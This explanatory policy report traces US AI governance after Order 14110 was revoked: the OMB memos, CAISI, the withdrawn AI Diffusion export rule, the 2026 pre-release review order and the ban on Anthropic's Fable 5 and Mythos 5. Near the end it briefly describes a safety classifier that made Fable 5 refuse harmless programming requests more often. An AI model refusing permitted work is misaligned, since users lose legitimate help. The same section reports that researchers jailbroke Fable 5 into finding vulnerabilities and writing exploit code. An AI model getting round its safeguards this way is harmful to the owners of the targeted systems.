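Defenders of the order argued that revoking it would leave the government knowing less about AI. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Defense One that the order was mostly about "information gathering", and that Congress and agencies could not design good rules without that information. This is a strong argument for the reporting duty, because officials would otherwise depend mainly on what developers chose to tell them. David Brody, a civil-rights lawyer, said that agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their own algorithms worked as intended or made decisions based on race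 or sex.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the work done under the order largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities, MeriTalk reported. In a late 2023 Ipsos poll cited by Defense One, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, such as standards and tests for safe AI. But only 39 percent of Republicans supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the country.

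Parts of the industry have since reconsidered. In June 2026, after the government began restricting individual models, executives called this improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

### The reporting duty and the proposed rule

The duty to report ended on January 20, 2025. The same day, Trump told agencies to stop issuing new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. This halted both the quarterly reporting rule and a January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, according to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the reporting rule since then.

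Trump left Obama's 2012 order in place, and the DPA still allows the government to demand information from industry, so Commerce could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to do so, along with the thresholds and the list of things to report. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced models that relies on voluntary review, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks are similar to those in Biden's order.

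### The budget office memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, wrote two memos under Biden's order. M-24-10, from March 2024, covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, from October 2024, covered how they buy it. Neither lapsed when Trump revoked the order. M-24-10, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cited two statutes as well as the order as its basis.

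OMB replaced both memos on April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. OMB kept many of the earlier safeguards, although Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
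|---|---|---|
| AI uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses | One category, "high-impact" uses, with much the same coverage |
| Testing and impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Extra steps to check for and reduce it | No separate steps; impact assessments cover civil rights |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, a way to opt out where practicable, and an appeal | An appeal where appropriate |
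| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | One year, to April 2026 |
| If an agency cannot comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |
| Waivers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choice of supplier | No national preference | Strong preference for American AI |

According to ML Strategies, a consulting firm, "high-impact" AI includes systems whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit, jobs and similar benefits. A hospital tool or benefits algorithm that needed safeguards under Biden would probably still need them under Trump.

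The largest cut was to the measures on discrimination. M-24-10 had required extra practices on equity and fairness for systems that affect people's rights, according to the National Law Review. M-24-10 also had a waiver process, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes, so a second National Law Review article is misleading when it lists waivers among the main changes in the new memos. FAS says the new memo has similar elements but is more flexible and leaves more decisions to each agency. How much protection remains therefore depends on how strictly agencies apply the memo.

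Agencies must also keep publishing lists of the ways they use AI. They reported more than 1,700 uses at the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk. For the next round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites a 2022 statute and Trump's own December 2020 order, and still requires a separate entry for every high-impact use.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

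The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST under powers it had before the executive order. The Biden administration announced the institute and the order at almost the same time, and many people assumed that the order had created the institute. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted in January 2025 that the institute had "a separate legal foundation" but thought its future was unclear. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their latest models.

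The institute also had supporters in industry. ARI and a technology trade group had led a coalition of more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to authorize the institute by statute. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so. Days after the revocation, ARI predicted that the institute or a successor would continue, probably under a new name that stressed innovation and American leadership.

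In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship imposed in the name of security. But the center stayed within NIST, and its main task was still to test models through voluntary agreements with developers. Its priorities shifted toward national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and toward examining foreign models.

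A commerce secretary could still close CAISI or change its purpose without a vote, a weakness its supporters wanted Congress to fix. A bill called the GAAIA would establish CAISI in statute, let it make rules and have it oversee mandatory audits, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Without such a law, even the public record of CAISI's work depends on the department. In May 2026 Commerce announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

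### The national security memorandum

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which Order 14110 had called for. In it, he told defense and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI and made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact in the federal government. Trump did not include the memorandum in his list of 78 revocations, but he told his national security adviser to review every such memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The recommendations went to the president, with no requirement to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the memorandum agencies still follow. The institute's role survived in practice, because Commerce gave it to CAISI.

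### Guidance that agencies took down

In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, removed two AI documents from its website. One, from 2022, explained how hiring software can unlawfully screen out people with disabilities. The other, from May 2023, explained how an employer could check whether its software rejected applicants of one race or sex much more often than others. Their removal came from the same change of government as the revocation, but was not a legal consequence of it, because both documents were older than Biden's order.

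An employer whose software discriminates can still lose in court, but the commission no longer offers advice on how to avoid discriminating. A federal case is also less likely, because in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that are neutral on their face but produce unequal results.

The Labor Department also took down guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, which it had written because Biden's order required it. Trump had revoked that order and, on January 21, 2025, had also revoked the 1965 executive order that barred contractors from discriminating by race or sex. Most of the duties that the guidance explained came from the 1965 order.

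Agencies could not take down a binding regulation in the same way. The Biden administration had issued a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements for health programs to AI tools, and Kaushik pointed out before the election that revoking such rules would require a new rulemaking.

### Why some parts survived

In July 2024 an unnamed source at a technology trade association told Defense One that repeal would be mostly "inconsequential", apart from the reporting duty, because many of the deadlines had already passed. This was largely right for the reports and technical guides that agencies had already published, which needed nothing further from the order. But the source overlooked how much a new administration could do to finished work that was still in use, such as the OMB memos and the hiring guidance.

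A separate legal basis helped some parts of the order survive, but it was not enough. The reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute both rested on powers that predated Biden's order, yet the duty ended while the institute continued. In both cases the law allowed the government to act but did not require it to, so the outcome depended on what Trump's appointees wanted. Large AI companies had asked Congress to protect the institute, whose testing was voluntary, while some technology companies had opposed using the DPA to compel reports. The lists of AI uses were more secure than either because Congress had required them.

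It would also have been awkward for Trump to abolish a system that he had helped to start. In the January 2025 fact sheet, the White House took credit for the first guidance on AI in federal agencies, from 2020, and OMB could present its new memos as a return to his approach. Trump also initially kept two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, on AI data centers and on cybersecurity. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that the data center order survived because Trump wanted the AI sector to grow. Trump replaced it with his own in July.

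If BIS had issued a final rule, the reporting duty would probably have lasted longer, though perhaps only by months. BIS cited Order 14110 as one source of its authority, but it also cited the DPA and Obama's 2012 order, so the rule could have stayed in force after the revocation. Trump's appointees would have needed a new rule-making to repeal it, unless Congress canceled it first by joint resolution. But BIS could also have stopped sending companies its questions without repealing the rule.

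## United States: the export rule on AI chips and model weights, withdrawn before it applied

BIS did finish another AI rule a week before Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued on January 13, 2025, was a binding regulation on exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

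### Three groups of countries

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the controls to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Those controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from foreign militaries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed large numbers of chips going to any country, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. It required a license for all exports of the chips but exempted most sales to close partners.

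The rule applied to chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, then a common chip for training models, has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", or TPP per square millimeter, was at least 5.92.

The rule based an exporter's obligations on where the buyer was located and where its parent company had its headquarters. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries.

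| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No license if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions | No license for companies based in this group |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | License, within a national cap; small orders exempt | License, with a presumption of denial |
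| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Existing strict controls | License, with a presumption of denial |

According to LexBlog, each country in the middle group could receive chips totaling 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could as much as double that limit for a government that promised to protect the chips. A single buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under the small-order exemption described in Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users" by agreeing to security measures that BIS could verify.

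### The control on model weights

The rule contained the first US export controls on model weights, as the law firm Steptoe noted. A thief can send copied weights anywhere in the world instantly, which makes them harder to control than chips. BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations (Nikakhtar, Pozza and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*). Biden had used the same figure for the reporting duty in his 2023 order. The requirement also covered some models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

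Developers could have stored controlled weights outside the United States only under what BIS called "stringent security conditions". Cloud companies would have had to treat certain requests to train a model with controlled weights as a warning sign, and check whether the customer could lawfully receive the finished weights. BIS did not restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also did not restrict the use of closed models over the internet, so a customer in India could still have used a frontier model that ran in Virginia.

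BIS expected the rule's benefits to include time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread around the world. Many developers had promised to protect their weights, but the rule would have made some of that protection a condition of doing business abroad.

### The objections, and the case for the rule

The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with the countries placed in the second tier. BIS also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The complaint about complexity was fair, because BIS had amended ten parts of the export regulations and created three new license exceptions, each with its own conditions.

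The diplomatic complaint also had some merit. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so a data-center company in Warsaw would have faced limits that a competitor in Berlin would not, even though both operate in the EU's single market. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies before the withdrawal.

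Nvidia publicly opposed the rule, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). TechRound, citing The Register, describes months of lobbying by chip designers and cloud companies, who warned that strict limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department's reasons for rescinding the rule closely matched the industry's objections, which suggests that the lobbying helped. But Trump had already revoked Biden's main AI order and needed little persuading.

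BIS had answered some of these objections in the rule itself. It said that Chinese companies were already using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not buy at home, so controls on China alone would let some chips through. It had also exempted small orders and left trade with partners nearly unchanged. This is a good answer to the claim that the rule would severely restrict ordinary business, but a weaker one to the warning about Chinese suppliers, because a middle-group country that expected to reach its cap would have had a reason to buy from Huawei.

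### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

The May announcement was a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. In a PDF dated May 12, the department said that it had "initiated" a rescission, but on a web page dated May 13 it said that it had "announced" one. It later confirmed that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rule removed it. BIS did not publish the formal rescission, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in the Federal Register until November 19, 2026.

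For most of those 18 months, the law required licenses that the government had promised not to demand. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to look into the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that members can try to cancel it. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO's general counsel concluded that the planned rescission was not yet final and so did not have to go to Congress, but that the blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule and the department should have submitted it.

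Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies can set enforcement priorities, and cited the Education Department's decision to withhold penalties for missed student-loan payments for 12 months. Those borrowers still owed the money, but Commerce had set aside every duty in the rule for everyone, and had told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

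GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and the department kept its policy. Companies faced a small legal risk, because the government has five years to penalize an export violation and a later administration might take a different view. Pillsbury, a law firm, thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. They would have a better claim than companies that guess how an agency will use its discretion, because the department had put its policy in writing.

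The gap also cast doubt on an older and more important control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so companies asked whether it had lapsed with the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS replied on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses in the meantime, though Trump officials disputed that any gap existed. The article puts the gap at 18 months, but BIS clarified the requirement just over a year after the press release.

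### Why the rule fell so easily

BIS could have avoided this confusion by repealing the Diffusion Rule with a short notice in May 2025, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change export rules without first asking for comments. By contrast, when BIS suspended another rule for a year in November 2025, it published a formal notice in the Federal Register. That rule, issued in September, had extended some export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. A second notice, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

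Export rules, including the Diffusion Rule, lack the protections that make most regulations hard to repeal. The government can withdraw them without first taking public comments, and the 2018 Act also exempts them from lawsuits under the APA.

The rule's timing also made it easier to withdraw. BIS had given companies four months to prepare, which put the compliance date well into the next presidency, so Trump's officials could stop the rule without interrupting any shipments. Companies may have spent money getting ready, but none had built a business around the new system. If the rule had applied for a year or two, operators of data centers with validated status might have defended it, because they would have had access to chips that their competitors lacked.

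### Chip policy after the rule

In January 2025, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The prediction was correct about the concern that chips were reaching China through other countries, though BIS took 18 months to address that concern in a new regulation.

On the day of the withdrawal, BIS issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). All three interpreted existing law and set no caps. In one, BIS warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew a buyer would use chips to train AI models for military or weapons purposes in countries such as China. In another, it advised companies on how to keep buyers from diverting chips. In the third, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend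 chips could break US export law, with penalties that include imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to promote exports of American AI technology. In January 2026 BIS relaxed the rules for China, which Biden's officials had left under the tightest controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for some chips. An exporter could ship China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it shipped to American users, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorized remote users.

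In its official agenda, the government had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule with "a more streamlined framework". BIS sent a draft of the replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, which draws on Reuters, says that the withdrawal appeared on a government website without a press release.

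BIS (2026) said that the rule it finally published in November 2026 was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Unlike Biden's rule, it took effect on the day it was published, but data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

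The interim final rule mainly targets remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

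Citing the risk that buyers would pass chips on, BIS also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting conditions. All five countries had been in Biden's middle group, so on this point BIS adopted a narrower version of the argument it had dismissed in 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, it also kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: an exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

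BIS deleted the export control category it had created for model weights and did not replace it. Apart from a June 2026 export directive on two named models, the government again relies on developers' own policies for the security of frontier weights stored abroad.

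## United States: the 2026 attempts to review frontier models before release

In 2026 the Trump administration began to intervene in the release of individual AI models. On May 21 Trump canceled the signing of an order on pre-release testing, and on June 2 he signed a nearly identical one. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and on June 30 it lifted the ban. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it.

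### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model.

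The concern quickly spread beyond one company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, and described the White House as preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for new models. On May 5 the administration announced CAISI's new testing agreements with developers, according to the accounting firm EY.

Anthropic and the government were already in a legal fight when the company announced Mythos. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute later made it hard to tell whether officials were acting because the model was dangerous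 or because they disliked the company.

### The order Trump canceled

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign a review order on the afternoon of May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

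David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played a large part in the decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Sacks called Trump that morning without telling other officials. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that he raised the matter the night before. In both accounts, he told Trump that companies feared voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China. Politico also reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Sacks's intervention is the better-supported explanation because Trump publicly repeated his argument about China.

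Others in Trump's coalition wanted the government to do more. Bessent was reportedly among the officials who took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft Trump rejected was about as mild as the government could write. Most of it dealt with the government's own cyber defenses, and the testing was voluntary for developers. The two lawyers accepted that a company that waited up to 90 days would release its model later than a rival that did not, and that CAISI might not have enough staff to keep up with new models. One analyst they cited had counted six model releases in a recent three-month period.

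They mainly argued that officials would intervene anyway. Without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that varied by case, and would improvise once a serious cyber threat appeared. They called this "a recipe for overreach" on May 26, 17 days before the ban on foreign users.

### What Trump signed on June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. Politico had already published the May draft. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the draft and the signed order nearly identical, and the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes.

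| Subject | Draft of May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | "Covered frontier models", defined by advanced cyber capabilities | Same |
| Who sets the threshold | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Same |
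| How officials measure capabilities | A classified benchmarking process | Same |
| Who picks the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Same |
| Participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Licensing | Does not authorize a mandatory license or approval before release | Same |
| Commerce's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

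BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise, since some industry officials had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

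Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and the shorter window, and had pushed for the ban on licensing. That may be true, but the voluntary framework and the licensing ban were already in the May draft, so they cannot explain why Trump changed his mind. The shorter window can explain part of it. The rest is probably timing, because the cancellation gave Sacks and the White House staff another chance to discuss the text with Trump, which they did on June 1.

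O'Brien described the 30 days as a review period before public release, but the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places them before a developer shares the model with trusted partners. Those partners would then use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before everyone else got access, so the public could wait well over a month.

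The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's Order 14110 had also required developers to report on tests for biological weapons and self-replication. Trump did not tell agencies what to do if they found a serious problem during the 30 days, so a developer could hear that its model was dangerous and still release it on schedule.

The licensing clause is also weaker than it seems. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, so officials can still impose one under another law. A later clause preserves departments' existing powers, and another prevents companies from enforcing any part of the order in court.

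The White House tried to address fears about both the models and their regulation. It said developers would share "cutting-edge cyber models" to help protect critical infrastructure, but the government would not oversee all new models because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it too, but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". His criticism of the timing is fair, since Trump had ended the duty to report on frontier models in January 2025 and then had to find another way to learn about them. But Trump did not restore that duty. His officials could only ask for access, whereas Biden's could demand test results from every developer above a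 threshold.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order "a step in the right direction" in an interview with O'Brien. But he worried about how much discretion it gave the NSA director, who could decide which models to examine without publishing the criteria. Londoño warned that officials could "weaponize" this discretion against a company they were fighting, and gave Anthropic as an example.

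### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

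Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

The ban also cut off people using the models for defense. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it covered cyber defenders in partner countries. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate work.

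### The evidence behind the ban

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said he gave no details. The company learned separately that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

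Researchers at Amazon had found the method. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Baran, Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that administration officials said Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously.

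Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If these results are right, the ban did not keep any new ability from foreign spies, who could have used a rival product.

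Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also said CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for that. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

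The government has a stronger case if the jailbreak is treated as a warning. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Amazon's researchers had got past one of them within days. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, at some point. An official who believed one was close might reasonably want to pause the release. But that argument would justify pausing access for everyone, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one.

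### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell one company that it needs a license for particular exports. He cited a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown examined both in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and found little precedent for what he had done.

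The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule covered only the weights. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not receive the weights, and BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none.

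The worldwide scope was the weakest part legally. The regulation on military intelligence applies to named countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick required a license for a user in Canada or Japan as well. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave him some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for restricting every foreigner on that basis.

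*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick from Representative Liccardo's office, described the ban as a significant new use of export powers and raised questions about its effect on other developers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to set aside the directive, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute. The department withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which probably left a court with little reason to decide the question. Lutnick and his successors can therefore still rely on his legal theory.

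The department's policy also contradicted itself. It was still refusing to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it considered too burdensome, but that rule would have let foreigners use closed models over the internet. The June directive stopped them from doing so completely and without notice.

### How the department lifted the ban

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. The government kept Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, offline for a few more days. This made some sense, because officials knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5.

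On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The letter, as Baran describes it, based the decision on commitments from Anthropic to:

- look for security risks proactively and report them;
- work with the government on how it releases its current and future models;
- disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

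Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if "circumstances change", a condition no company can control. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the commitments as an exchange for lifting the ban. India's ministry, by contrast, dropped its permission clause in 2024 without asking companies for anything in return.

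Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff and computing power to help the testers, and would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These are frontier safety commitments in the usual sense, but Anthropic published them on the day the government lifted a ban on its most important product, so it is hard to call them voluntary. Anthropic says much of the work was already under way.

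The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Neither side said publicly whether the new classifier, the commitments or the review of the evidence had persuaded Lutnick. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that the specific reason was unclear.

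### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

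OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Such approval went further than the June order, under which developers and officials would choose trusted partners together. Officials had not yet designed the framework for making those choices.

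Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The company wanted a "repeatable process for future model releases". In a post on X quoted by the security news site teiss, Altman called thorough safety checks reasonable but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. That delay was much shorter than the 30 days in the June order or the 90 days in the draft. The uncertainty was probably worse for OpenAI than the delay, since it had planned an open launch and nobody had told it how long the review would take or what the model had to pass.

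### Whether the review was voluntary

When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official disputed the phrase. The official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", citing the licensing clause in the June order.

Lutnick had described the process differently on June 30, when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He had also required a license for the model, with penalties for going without one. The official's description fits OpenAI better, because nobody had formally ordered that company to do anything.

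But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued that the company must have taken note of this when it "voluntarily" agreed to the limits. OpenAI has not said so, and it had its own reasons to want testing. Still, a White House request carries more weight two weeks after such a ban, and the voluntary system worked partly because companies now knew the government might ban their models too.

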